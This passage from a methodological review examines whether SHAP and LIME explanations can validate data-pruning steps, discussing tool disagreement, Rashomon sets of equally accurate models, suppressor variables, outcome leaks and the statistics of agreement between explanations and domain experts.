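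The researchers had planned to average the two sets of scores because they expected the combination to be more robust. They concluded that averaging rankings with different orders produces a ranking that is "not the consensus of anything". They suggest combining the lists of variables instead and ignoring the order.

### Local scores that are not fully local

SHAP's score for one case includes averages over other cases. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP can therefore credit a variable that plays no part in the model's local behaviour, even when the variables are independent and the calculation is exact.

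For example, a hypothetical model predicts yield from rainfall alone in unirrigated fields and from fertilizer alone in irrigated ones. Half the fields are irrigated, and rainfall, fertilizer and irrigation are independent. Rainfall and fertilizer are measured as differences from their averages. In an unirrigated field where both are 2, the model predicts 2. The SHAP values are 1.5 for rainfall, 0.5 for fertilizer and 0 for irrigation.

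Changing the fertilizer in this field would not change the prediction. SHAP still gives fertilizer a nonzero value because some of its subsets leave out irrigation, and for those it averages over irrigated fields too. It gives irrigation a value of zero because irrigation's contributions cancel, although irrigation determines which of the other two variables the model uses. Amoukou and Brunel show that LIME also has trouble finding the locally important variables in models of this kind.

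They propose a compromise between local and global explanations. For each variable, they train a model without it and record how much worse the prediction becomes for each case. They then group cases with similar patterns of loss and average within each group. In the drainage example, the flooded fields could form their own group, where drainage would rank first. Unlike SHAP and LIME, this method also uses the real outcomes.

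### The two soybean plots

In Franics and Darr's soybean study, LIME's top two variables for one field were soil moisture and temperature, while SHAP's top two for 100 fields were rainfall and fertilizer, giving a feature agreement of zero. Two pairs drawn at random from the ten input variables that the researchers describe would also have nothing in common 62% of the time.

The lists could differ because of the choice of tool or the choice of cases. The researchers could have tested which by running SHAP on the single field and LIME on all 100. If SHAP had also put soil moisture first for the single field, the choice of cases would probably be responsible. If LIME had still put soil moisture first across the 100 fields, the choice of tool would be the more likely cause.

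Francis and Darr instead treated both plots as support for the pruning. They said LIME's leading variables had survived pruning, but the model was trained on the pruned data, so LIME could only rank variables that had survived. They said SHAP's leading variables matched agricultural knowledge. The two lists had no leading variable in common, yet both were counted in favour of the pruning, so it is hard to think of a plausible list that would have counted against it.

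### Stable accuracy and changing explanations

Teams that change their data often check that accuracy held up and assume that the explanations did too. Patel (2026) tested this assumption in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* by making a small change to one column. He trained a random forest on American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. He sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, and explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people each time. The bins covered either equal ranges of age or equal numbers of people.

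Patel also reran each tool on the unchanged data with new random seeds. He counted a change in the score for age as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes from these reruns.

| Age column | AUC | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class | Large LIME change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ages | 0.9138 | – | – | – |
| 3 equal ranges | 0.9097 | 5.8% | 94% | 55% |
| 5 equal ranges | 0.9125 | 1.7% | 73% | 0% |
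| 10 equal ranges | 0.9133 | 0.8% | 52% | 0% |
| 3 equal groups | 0.9121 | 1.7% | 90% | 0% |
| 5 equal groups | 0.9125 | 3.3% | 85% | 0% |
| 10 equal groups | 0.9134 | 0.8% | 45% | 0% |

AUC never fell by more than about 0.004, yet in five of the six versions, age's SHAP score changed by a large amount for most people while their predicted class stayed the same. Even small changes counted as "large" because KernelSHAP's random variation was tiny. With ten equal groups, the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three equal ranges, it was about two percentage points, which is enough to matter to someone who reads the sizes of the scores.

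LIME's changes were mostly no bigger than its own random variation, but this does not make LIME more reliable, because its scores varied several times as much as SHAP's when Patel reran the tools on unchanged data. SHAP's larger response may also be partly due to its definition, which requires its scores to add up to the prediction and therefore to change when the prediction does.

The rankings hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 between the old and new orders. The top three variables were typically the same in every version, so an expert who looked only at the top of the list would not have noticed the change in scores. Patel's study covers one column, one dataset and one model, but it shows that scores can change even when accuracy and rankings are stable.

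### Balancing the classes

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, changed the rows instead. They used British primary-care records to predict lung cancer, which about 0.6% of the patients had. To balance the training data, they kept all 6,730 patients with cancer and randomly deleted all but 6,730 of the 1.1 million healthy ones.

The researchers compared models trained on this balanced set with models trained on equally large sets containing fewer cancer patients, down to the original 0.6%. They explained each model's predictions for the same 100 test patients and compared the top ten variables. As the share of cancer patients fell, both SHAP and LIME explanations moved further from those of the balanced model. At the original share, rank agreement was below 10% for both tools and all three model types. The random forest's AUC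 stayed high throughout, so a team that checked only its AUC could have missed the change.

Their version of rank agreement is stricter than Krishna and colleagues' because it divides by the number of variables that appear on either list. In the five-variable example, it would give 2/5 instead of 2/4. That alone cannot explain a figure below 10%, but two other features of the design might explain part of it. The set with the original proportions contained only 82 cancer patients, so those models had few cases to learn from. The researchers also did not train models on a second balanced sample, which would have shown how much the rankings vary when the proportions stay the same. The balanced model served as the reference point, but its explanations were not necessarily correct.

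### Whether pruning raises agreement

SHAP and LIME have more room to disagree when columns are correlated, since one tool can give more weight to a column while the other gives more to its near-copy. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's loan grade partly reflected the interest rate and any previous default. SHAP ranked the interest rate 12th and previous default 16th out of 17, although both were leading predictors in a simple logistic regression. Removing overlapping columns before training might therefore make SHAP and LIME agree more.

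Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *I Choose You* for systems that detect attacks on computer networks. They used six selection methods to keep ten variables, trained models on them, and compared the five variables ranked highest by SHAP with the five ranked highest by LIME. A variable counted as shared only if it was in both top fives with the same sign. They also measured ordered agreement, the number of matches from the top of the two lists down to the first mismatch.

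The first tests used synthetic data with five useful variables and up to 50 extra ones. When the extras were exact copies, a method that groups correlated variables and keeps one from each group raised agreement the most. A method that scores each variable separately did worse than random selection, because it tended to keep several copies of the strongest variable. When the extras were pure noise, the grouping method sometimes kept them, and agreement fell.

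The most revealing test added useful variables. Models pruned to ten variables lost accuracy, and only the full models, which used every variable, kept it. Yet SHAP and LIME agreed less on the top five variables of the full models than on those of the pruned models. Random selection produced the highest ordered agreement but much lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a random set may contain one strong variable among weak ones, which makes it easy for both tools to rank that variable first.

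On three real network datasets, feature selection sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, and the gains were generally modest. For a neural network on one dataset, cutting about 70 variables to 10 raised agreement only slightly, and the selection method that raised it most reduced predictive performance by about 5%. Chance alone should have raised agreement more, because the expected overlap of two random top-five lists, ignoring signs, rises from 7% to 50% after such a cut. A small increase is therefore not evidence that SHAP and LIME describe the model more consistently.

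If a team keeps only five columns, the top-five lists from SHAP and LIME must contain the same variables, whatever the team deleted. With more columns the lists can differ, but the value of their overlap as evidence still depends on how often it would occur after a bad pruning. Suppose SHAP and LIME agree after 80% of sound prunings and 70% of harmful ones. If a team initially considered both equally likely, agreement would raise the probability that its pruning was sound only from 50% to 53%. In Dietz and colleagues' test with useful extras, ordered agreement would have wrongly favoured the random selection.

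Disagreement is not good evidence against a pruning step either. SHAP and LIME can give opposite signs to the same variable and both be right, as with the Nigerian shipment. They can also disagree about two columns that carry the same information, and then it might be safe to delete either column but not both.

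## Whether explanations recover the variables that drive the outcome

Even when SHAP and LIME agree on a model's top variables and are right about the model, they describe only its predictions. For example, we can infer that rainfall affects crop yield from a model's use of rainfall only if the model has learned the data-generating process, the mechanism that produced the outcomes. Many other patterns in the data may predict almost as well.

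SHAP splits credit between near-copies of a variable because it averages over every order in which variables can join the model. This averaging therefore doesn't protect a ranking from multicollinearity. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* acknowledges that many of its variables, such as obesity, diabetes and inactivity, could be highly correlated, but wrongly concludes from the averaging that its ranking of contributing factors was "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity".

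*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and found that 42.5% treated explanations as evidence about the real outcome. A typical case is to write that a variable increases customer churn when SHAP has shown only that it raises the predicted risk of churn. The count includes claims of association as well as claims of cause.

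The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Human coders and a language model classified the papers, and the researchers re-examined their disagreements. One criterion for misuse is a severity score of 4, but the scale in the published prompt stops at 3, so the exact percentages may depend on unreported details.

### A simulation with known answers

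Wang and colleagues then simulated data to find out how often such readings would be correct. In their demonstration, 5,000 simulated phone users either download an app or don't. Privacy concern has the largest coefficient in magnitude (−2.0) in the formula that generates the downloads, followed by technical skill (1.2) and peer influence (0.8), with all variables on the same scale. XGBoost trained on this data reached 72% accuracy, but SHAP ranked peer influence first.

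Correlation may be part of the reason. Privacy concern and technical skill have opposite effects on downloading and a correlation of about 0.63, so each hides part of the other's effect. On its own, technical skill is almost unrelated to downloading (1.2 − 2.0 × 0.63 = −0.06). A marketing expert would probably find it plausible that peer influence ranks first.

The main experiment used 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and 10, 20 or 30 variables. The researchers varied the strength of correlation, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset they searched several types of model, kept the one that did best in validation, and scored its explanations in two ways.

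Direction alignment tests whether an explanation gets the direction of a variable's effect right. The researchers take one case and move one variable up or down by one, two or three standard deviations while holding the others fixed. The true formula gives the real change in the outcome, ΔY, and SHAP gives the change in the variable's score, Δe. The direction score is the share of these comparisons in which:

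Δe × ΔY > 0

A perfect explanation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. When the real change is negligible, the SHAP value must also barely change. For LIME, Δe is the coefficient times the size of the step. The measure uses changes in SHAP values rather than the values themselves, so it avoids the sign conflict that arose with the Nigerian shipment.

Strength alignment is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the variables by mean absolute SHAP, one computed from the trained model and the other from the true formula. The LIME version compares two LIME rankings. The benchmark therefore treats SHAP's ranking for the true formula as correct. It can detect when a model has learned the wrong formula, but not problems with SHAP's definition of importance, such as those in the taxicab and secret-holder games.

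Average alignment was high on both measures, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But both tools had long tails of poor results, and in the worst datasets SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5. The LIME result is more serious because random guessing would do as well, whereas SHAP's rank correlation of 0.5 means the order is still partly right.

More accurate models generally had better explanations. The researchers trained 12 more models per dataset, with accuracies from 70% to 90%, and found that SHAP's direction score was 0.104 higher for each increase of five percentage points in accuracy. Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation, but some accurate models also had poor explanations.

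Of the data's properties, correlation between variables worsened the explanations' scores the most. It is hard to tell how far this applies to real tables, because each dataset has only one correlated pair, and in 27 of the 81 datasets the correlation is set to 1, which makes the two columns identical. The true formula still gives each copy its own random coefficient, sometimes with opposite signs, and no amount of data could show how the effect divides between them. Some of the worst scores may come from these datasets. Real tables have fewer exact copies but often many more correlated columns.

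### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Accuracy doesn't settle the matter because a dataset rarely singles out one model. In symbols, the Rashomon set of almost equally good models is:

R = { M : error(M) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε within which formulas count as fitting about equally well. Noise and limited data increase the number of formulas that do.

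Wang and colleagues collected the ten best models for each of their datasets, all within three percentage points of accuracy, and ranked the variables in each model by mean absolute SHAP. In one extreme case, a variable in a dataset of 20 ranked first in one model and 11th in another. Across all the datasets, the gap between a variable's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of variables, or two places in a list of 20.

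An expert normally sees only one of these models. Suppose an agronomist approves any ranking with rainfall in the top five, and rainfall ranks that high in six of ten equally good models. If the model shown is picked at random, the pruning has a 60% chance of approval, whether or not it was sound. Two teams with the same pruned data who each randomly picked a different one of the ten models would get opposite verdicts 53% of the time. The usual rule of picking the most accurate model doesn't remove the luck, because with 1,000 test cases, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so chance can decide which of several close models scores highest.

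Real data show similar disagreement. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP values between pairs of models on cases that all five put in the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the variables had a correlation below 0.5. The top three variables differed by at least one in 76.8% of pairs, though only 8% had none in common.

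For the American census data, one of these datasets, the explanations attributed XGBoost's income predictions mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation. They attributed the same predictions from logistic regression to education, sex and age. A labour economist could accept either list. However, the two models fit the definition of a Rashomon set only loosely, because logistic regression was on average 3.5 points less accurate than XGBoost across the datasets, and two models can put a person in the same class while giving quite different probabilities.

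A team could also exploit the choice of model to get the explanation it wants. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this explanation hackability. It finds the variable that appears most often in the top k across the near-optimal models, then measures hackability as the share of those models whose top k leaves it out. If that variable were in the top five of only 70% of the models, hackability would be 30%. This may happen without bad faith if a team keeps adjusting its model until the ranking looks sensible.

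On some datasets, different models get similar explanations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME gave the same top variable for all 27 models of wine quality in nearly every test case, although the models came from two families. The researchers note that the dataset is fairly simple. SHAP's top variables varied more, so LIME may also have missed some differences between the models.

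### Agreement across models as a warning sign

If disagreement between good models reveals that the data don't settle which variables matter, a team could measure it without knowing the truth. Wang and colleagues tested this on their ten models per dataset. They defined explanation agreement as the average rank correlation between the models' variable rankings, and prediction agreement as the average share of cases that two models classify alike. They then correlated both with alignment across the 81 datasets:

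| | SHAP direction | SHAP strength | LIME direction | LIME strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation agreement | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Prediction agreement | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Explanation agreement was a good indicator of whether the ranking was right. In a straight-line fit, it would account for about 63% of the variation in SHAP's strength alignment, compared with less than 1% for prediction agreement. Neither measure was much use for judging direction.

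A team with no ground truth can train about ten models of several types, keep those with nearly equal accuracy, and compare their SHAP rankings before showing any of them to an expert. If the rankings differ widely, the expert's opinion of one of them is weak evidence about the data. Wang and colleagues caution that high agreement does not guarantee a correct explanation.

Agreement depends on which models the team compares. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* reports an average correlation of 0.94 between rankings from 20 runs of the same neural network design, and calls the ranking robust. In Thackshanaramana's data, two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and a logistic regression. A team that compares only similar models will therefore tend to overestimate agreement.

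Even one type of model can rank features differently at different settings. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to gene data from tumours and normal tissue, using 100 strengths of the penalty that shrinks coefficients. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but the gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. A team that tried only a narrow range of penalties would have seen consistent rankings.

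Ten models may also be too few. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from small groups of decision trees with those from 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a banking dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22 for a single tree and 0.64 for 100 trees. On a diabetes dataset, it was 0.71 for a single tree and 0.89 for 100. These rankings came from leaving out one variable at a time rather than from SHAP, but they suggest that the number of models needed varies a lot between datasets.

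Wang and colleagues averaged explanations over ten models in their simulations, and they report in both the main text and the appendix that serious errors remained. They give conflicting results for SHAP's direction alignment, which averaging improved according to the main text but made significantly worse according to the appendix.

Bensmail found a different problem with averaging by simulating 350 analysts, who each averaged explanations over their own range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. Typically, 41 of the 50 genes matched those of a single fitted model, but which model depended almost entirely on where the analyst had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 reports that used a conventional range.

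The most serious limit for pruning is that accurate models can all share the same error. In the earlier example, after the team deleted rainfall, every accurate model would rank soil moisture first, so the models would agree perfectly even though rainfall was missing. Agreement between models on the pruned data can show that the remaining columns produce a stable ranking, but it gives no information about what the deleted columns contained.

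Outcome leaks cause the same kind of shared error. An outcome leak is a column that carries information from the outcome, such as the number of trucks a farmer hired to carry the harvest. *FADO* (2026) tested three versions of SHAP on simulated causal systems that included leaks. The three versions agreed closely. Each scored the leak highest among the decoy variables, at 0.37 to 0.70, although changing the leak would not have affected the outcome. Different models would probably agree about a leak too, since it predicts the outcome so well. An expert who knows when each column was recorded could catch this error, which comparing models would not reveal.

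### Suppressors

A variable can also improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable in this case, because it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from blood pressure.

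The arithmetic is simple in a linear case. Suppose yield equals soil moisture, but the team has only a probe whose reading is moisture plus the temperature of the probe's casing. Moisture and casing temperature are independent, and both are measured from their averages with a variance of 1. The best model is:

prediction = reading − casing temperature

For a plot with a reading of 3 and a casing temperature of 2, the model correctly predicts 1. Interventional SHAP gives +3 to the reading and −2 to the temperature, which is the suppressor. Observational SHAP gives +1.25 and −0.25, so the temperature's score shrinks but doesn't reach zero. LIME without bins gives slopes of 1 and −1, which makes the two columns look equally important. Haufe and colleagues report proofs that Shapley values, SHAP and LIME can all credit suppressors.

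If the column were labelled just "temperature", an agronomist might approve of the model because heat affects soybeans, although this column is unrelated to the heat that reaches the plants. If it were labelled "casing temperature", the agronomist might recommend deleting it, although the model needs it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts can't straightforwardly validate or invalidate a model using explanations that assign importance to suppressors.

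Whether SHAP makes a mistake here depends on what "important" means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) requires an important variable to have a statistical association with the outcome, and by that standard the casing temperature should score zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, separate four definitions:

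- Structural importance: whether the best possible prediction requires the variable at all.
- Marginal importance: how much the variable improves prediction by itself.
- Conditional importance: how much it adds once all the others are known.
- Shapley importance: its average contribution to predictive performance over all orders.

Suppose the yield table also has a leaf-colour score, equal to moisture plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Leaf colour is a proxy, and the four definitions treat it very differently from the suppressor. The numbers are shares of the variance in yield:

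| Column | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Casing temperature (suppressor) | Yes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Leaf colour (proxy) | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |

A team using marginal importance would keep leaf colour and delete the casing temperature. Conditional importance supports the opposite choice, which is correct here because deleting the temperature loses a third of the variance and deleting leaf colour loses none. None of the three columns drives yield, since warming the probe or painting the leaves would not change the harvest. Even correct answers to all four questions would therefore leave the causal question open.

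Methods that correct for suppressors can therefore harm a pruning step. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME's and measures how each variable varies with that explanation's output among nearby cases. The casing temperature doesn't vary with the prediction, so its score would be zero. In a simulated test with one suppressor, LIME and KernelSHAP gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. This helps a scientist looking for variables related to the outcome, but a team that deleted every column with a zero score would lose the suppressor and the accuracy it added.

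It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues' simulations don't measure this, because every variable in them affects the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says its extent is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and recommends that researchers run simulations designed to resemble their own data.

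### The case for explanations as hypotheses

Several simulations give more favourable results. *φ-Table* ranked variables by SHAP and then fitted a linear model to find their directions. Over 100 repetitions, it recovered the signs of the truly directional linear variables without error. Many of the other top-ranked variables had no single direction to recover. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers computed SHAP from the known formula instead of a trained model.

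Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared boosted trees, a linear method and two tabular foundation models (pretrained networks that predict from labelled rows supplied as context) in 48 simulated settings, with 50 repetitions of each. For every model, they chose an importance method that suited the question. To estimate conditional importance, for example, they left out one variable, refitted the model, and measured the change in error on new data. When the outcome was a sum of linear or threshold effects, this procedure identified about 94 to 99% of the structurally important variables. With pure interactions, it identified around 80% for the foundation models and boosted trees, and 37% for the linear method.

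These are good results, but the procedures use the real outcomes, and the researchers set the number of variables each one selected. The results show that importance can often be recovered from data, but not that an ordinary SHAP plot recovers it.

Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo that used SHAP to find variables that might matter to restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions. Another study used SHAP to link production settings to quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then checked the findings in a real application.

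High average alignment is a reasonable basis for using explanations to generate hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the effort of testing it. It is a weaker basis for approving a pruning step, because a team has one dataset and can't tell from the average over 81 others whether alignment is low on its own.

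## How agreement with experts is measured

Researchers compare explanations with expert knowledge in three main ways. Some ask experts how important each variable is, ideally before showing them any explanation, and compare the answers with the SHAP ranking. Others show experts a finished plot or ranking and ask what they think of it. A third group consults no experts and states that the results match the literature.

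| Form of comparison | What the team records | What could count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the variables | Two lists and their overlap | An overlap below a level set in advance |
| Experts review a finished explanation | Scores, or a verdict on each variable | Low scores or rejected variables |
| Researchers judge the match themselves | A sentence in the paper | Only a mismatch that the researchers choose to report |

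### Experts rate the variables

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, trained a random forest on hospital records to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. Three paediatricians rated the importance of the variables on a five-point scale. The researchers ranked the variables by average rating and compared this ranking with the SHAP ranking.

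The paediatricians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. SHAP's top five were lowest pulse rate, peak temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The top fives shared one variable, cardiovascular disease, and the top tens shared three.

The data had up to 41 variables. Two top-ten lists drawn at random from 41 variables would share 2.4 on average, and would share three or more 46% of the time. Two random top-five lists would share at least one variable half the time. The overlap is therefore not evidence that SHAP and the paediatricians agreed. Liu and colleagues still wrote that the explainability "further validates" their approach, though they had not set a level of overlap that would have counted against it.

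The largest mismatch was for immunodeficiency and solid tumours, which paediatricians ranked high but which ranked very low in the model. The researchers suggest that doctors manage these children proactively, which makes early intensive care less likely. That may be right, but the two rankings may also measure different things. A doctor asked about importance may consider how dangerous a condition is for a child who has it, while mean absolute SHAP also depends on how many children have it.

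A dangerous condition can therefore rank low if few children have it, just as field drainage ranked below planting density because few fields had flooded. It would be fairer to ask the doctors which variables account for most of the differences in risk across all the children.

Researchers can also ask experts to agree on their expectations. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, used data from a company that builds machines for making tissue paper. Production experts and data analysts agreed on whether each variable's importance was low, medium or high. For a model that predicts the tissue's bulk, they rated three variables high, six medium and six low. The researchers then labelled SHAP's top three variables high, the next six medium and the rest low, and counted how many labels matched the experts'.

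A random ranking would match 36% of these labels on average, and 38% for a second model, which predicts the paper's resistance. Any score from this method should be compared with those baselines.

Alfeo and colleagues treat the experts' list as the ground truth, and they favour their own importance measure partly because it usually matched the list better than SHAP did. But a mismatch can occur because the experts are wrong, the model has learned the wrong pattern, or the explanation misdescribes the model. A tool that faithfully described a bad model would therefore score lower. The researchers attribute some of the lower scores on paper resistance to a less accurate model.

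### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose experts and SHAP each name five of a table's n variables. If both picked at random, the expected overlap would be 25/n, and the probability of sharing exactly m variables would be:

C(5, m) × C(n − 5, 5 − m) / C(n, 5)

As before, C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five variables from n.

| Variables to choose from | Expected overlap | Chance of three or more | Chance of four or more |
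|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 2.08 | 31% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 3.13 | 82% | 29% |

If experts and SHAP each pick five variables at random, an overlap of three would be fairly surprising with 20 variables but slightly below average with 8. A team that prunes 20 columns to 8 before consulting its experts will therefore probably see good agreement even if both sets of choices are random.

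The team can avoid this by asking the experts to choose from the original 20 columns. If the pruning step then kept 8 columns at random, on average two of the experts' five choices would remain and 1.25 would appear in SHAP's top five. The chance that the two lists share three or more columns would again be 7%. This also partly tests the deletion, because removing columns that the experts consider important lowers the overlap.

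Experts can also influence the starting list, as in the pneumonia study, where paediatricians helped select the candidate variables. Every variable they rated therefore already had some clinical support. Beating random choice is also a low standard, because a model and an expert can both pick out a few well-known risk factors whether or not the pruning was sound.

### Experts review a finished explanation

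In the smallest possible review, one expert gives a single verdict. In *SIM-Shapley* (2025), which proposes a faster way to estimate Shapley values, an emergency physician looked at the top-ranked variables for predicting deaths in hospital and confirmed that they were plausible.

A verdict on each variable is more informative. The clinical review in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* approved 18 of the top 20 variables. It also recorded whether Orphanet, a reference work on rare diseases, lists each symptom for the disorder. This is useful because other people can check the listings and Orphanet's list doesn't depend on the model.

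Even so, 18 out of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing how many lower-ranked symptoms would have passed the same review. If 80% of the candidate symptoms would have passed, a random set of 20 would score 18 or more about 21% of the time, compared with about 0.02% of the time if only half would have passed.

Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, used a questionnaire. They had trained models on 233 patients to classify whether their diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution then rated seven statements about the SHAP results, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

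| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The variables are consistent with clinical knowledge | 4.60 |
| The ranking reflects clinical importance | 4.20 |
| The summary plot is easy to understand | 3.60 |
| The single-patient plot shows contributions clearly | 3.80 |
| I would trust the model with these explanations | 4.00 |
| SHAP identifies risk factors that treatment could change | 4.40 |
| I would use the tool as an additional aid | 4.00 |

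The published means and standard deviations imply that nobody scored either of the first two statements below 3, the neutral answer. But these statements could not reveal a problem with the model's inputs. The researchers measured the most important input, weight regain, at the same time as remission. Another input, the patient's current HbA1c, is a measure of blood sugar that forms part of the definition of remission. When the researchers removed nine such variables, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760.

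A clinician can correctly say that weight regain and blood sugar fit clinical knowledge, even though a surgeon deciding whether to operate would not have either measurement. The researchers explain this limitation clearly, but the questionnaire had no question about whether each variable belonged in the model.

Algeffari and colleagues call their SHAP rankings "hypothesis-generating" and warn that they may be sensitive to sampling variation. This caution is reasonable because the results come from a small group at one hospital. But they also describe SHAP's main benefit as "a model validation mechanism", arguing that a model consistent with clinical knowledge is more believable. If the rankings are untested hypotheses, they cannot also validate the model that produced them.

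In another part of the study, they predicted that at least one behavioural variable, such as the number of daily meals or snacks, would be in SHAP's top five. The highest-ranked one came sixth, but they called the prediction "partially supported" because it held for the top seven. Setting a threshold in advance is good practice, but it only helps if missing the threshold counts as a failure.

### Clear, useful or correct

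People can recognise familiar variables in a plot without understanding what the plot measures. The clinicians in the surgery study rated the content of the SHAP plots higher than their clarity. Two said the summary plot needed more explanation, and one endocrinologist warned that clinicians might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

Other studies mainly measure how useful experts find an explanation. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed ten clinicians explanations of a heart-disease model, using three patient cases. On a scale from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful), the clinicians gave SHAP's global plots an average of 4.5, LIME's local explanations 3.1, and statements such as "reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" 4.2.

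This doesn't show that SHAP is better than LIME, because the SHAP plot summarised the whole model and LIME explained single patients. Comparing LIME with the SHAP plots for single patients would have been fairer, but the results table has no separate score for those plots, although the clinicians saw them. One clinician praised the global plot for highlighting the main risk drivers without requiring statistical expertise, and another found LIME too technical for routine use, but neither comment was about whether the explanation was right.

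In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) trained a language-processing model to find reports of architecture technical debt, meaning shortcuts in a program's structure that make it harder to maintain. Ten of the 17 researchers they invited rated LIME and SHAP explanations of the model's decisions. LIME scored higher on seven of eight attributes, including accessibility (4.00 against 2.40), while SHAP scored slightly higher on informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). Five of the ten researchers preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP, and one rated them equally effective.

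In both studies, experts praised the winning format for being easy to read, so the scores seem to depend heavily on chart type and audience. Neither study gives a reason to trust one tool's variables over the other's.

The words highlighted in the software study included "from", "class" and "camel", and Apache Camel is one of the ten software projects that supplied the data. Sutoyo and colleagues describe such irrelevant words as a limitation of the explanation methods. But the model may have learned to associate the project's name with technical debt, in which case the explanation was faithful and the model was at fault. The researchers could test this by deleting "camel" from some reports and checking whether the predictions changed.

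### Researchers who judge the match themselves

Hossain and colleagues also report that SHAP ranked systolic blood pressure first, followed by diastolic pressure and cholesterol, and that this order "aligns with clinical knowledge". That was the researchers' own judgement. The ten clinicians rated how useful the explanations were, so their score of 4.5 for the SHAP plot does not show that they agreed with the order.

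Researchers who judge the match themselves can easily explain away a result that doesn't fit. Algeffari and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted probability of remission was 0.24, below the model's baseline of 0.385. They list "persisting hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) among the reasons and give the patient's HbA1c as 5.5%. But they define remission as requiring an HbA1c below 6.5%, so 5.5% should count in the patient's favour. If it lowered the model's prediction, that contradicted clinical knowledge and should have been investigated. They instead present it as part of a clinically sensible account.

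### Agreement between experts

An average can hide disagreement among the experts. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 have the same average as three ratings of 4, but in the first case one expert thinks the variable hardly matters. The pneumonia study compares SHAP only with the average of three doctors' ratings. The experts in the tissue-paper study were asked to reach a consensus, so the final list doesn't show where they initially disagreed.

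*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses two standard measures of agreement to compare models, and both work equally well for people. Fleiss' kappa applies when each rater sorts variables into categories, such as important and unimportant:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose three agronomists each pick five important variables from 20. All three pick the same two variables, three more get two votes each, and another three get one vote each. The agronomists agree on 80% of the paired judgements (Pₒ), mostly because they all leave out the same 12 variables. Pₑ is 62.5%, so kappa is only 0.47.

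Kendall's W applies when the experts rank the variables. It compares the variables' rank totals and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. It also has to be compared with the value expected by chance, because three random rankings have an average W of 0.33.

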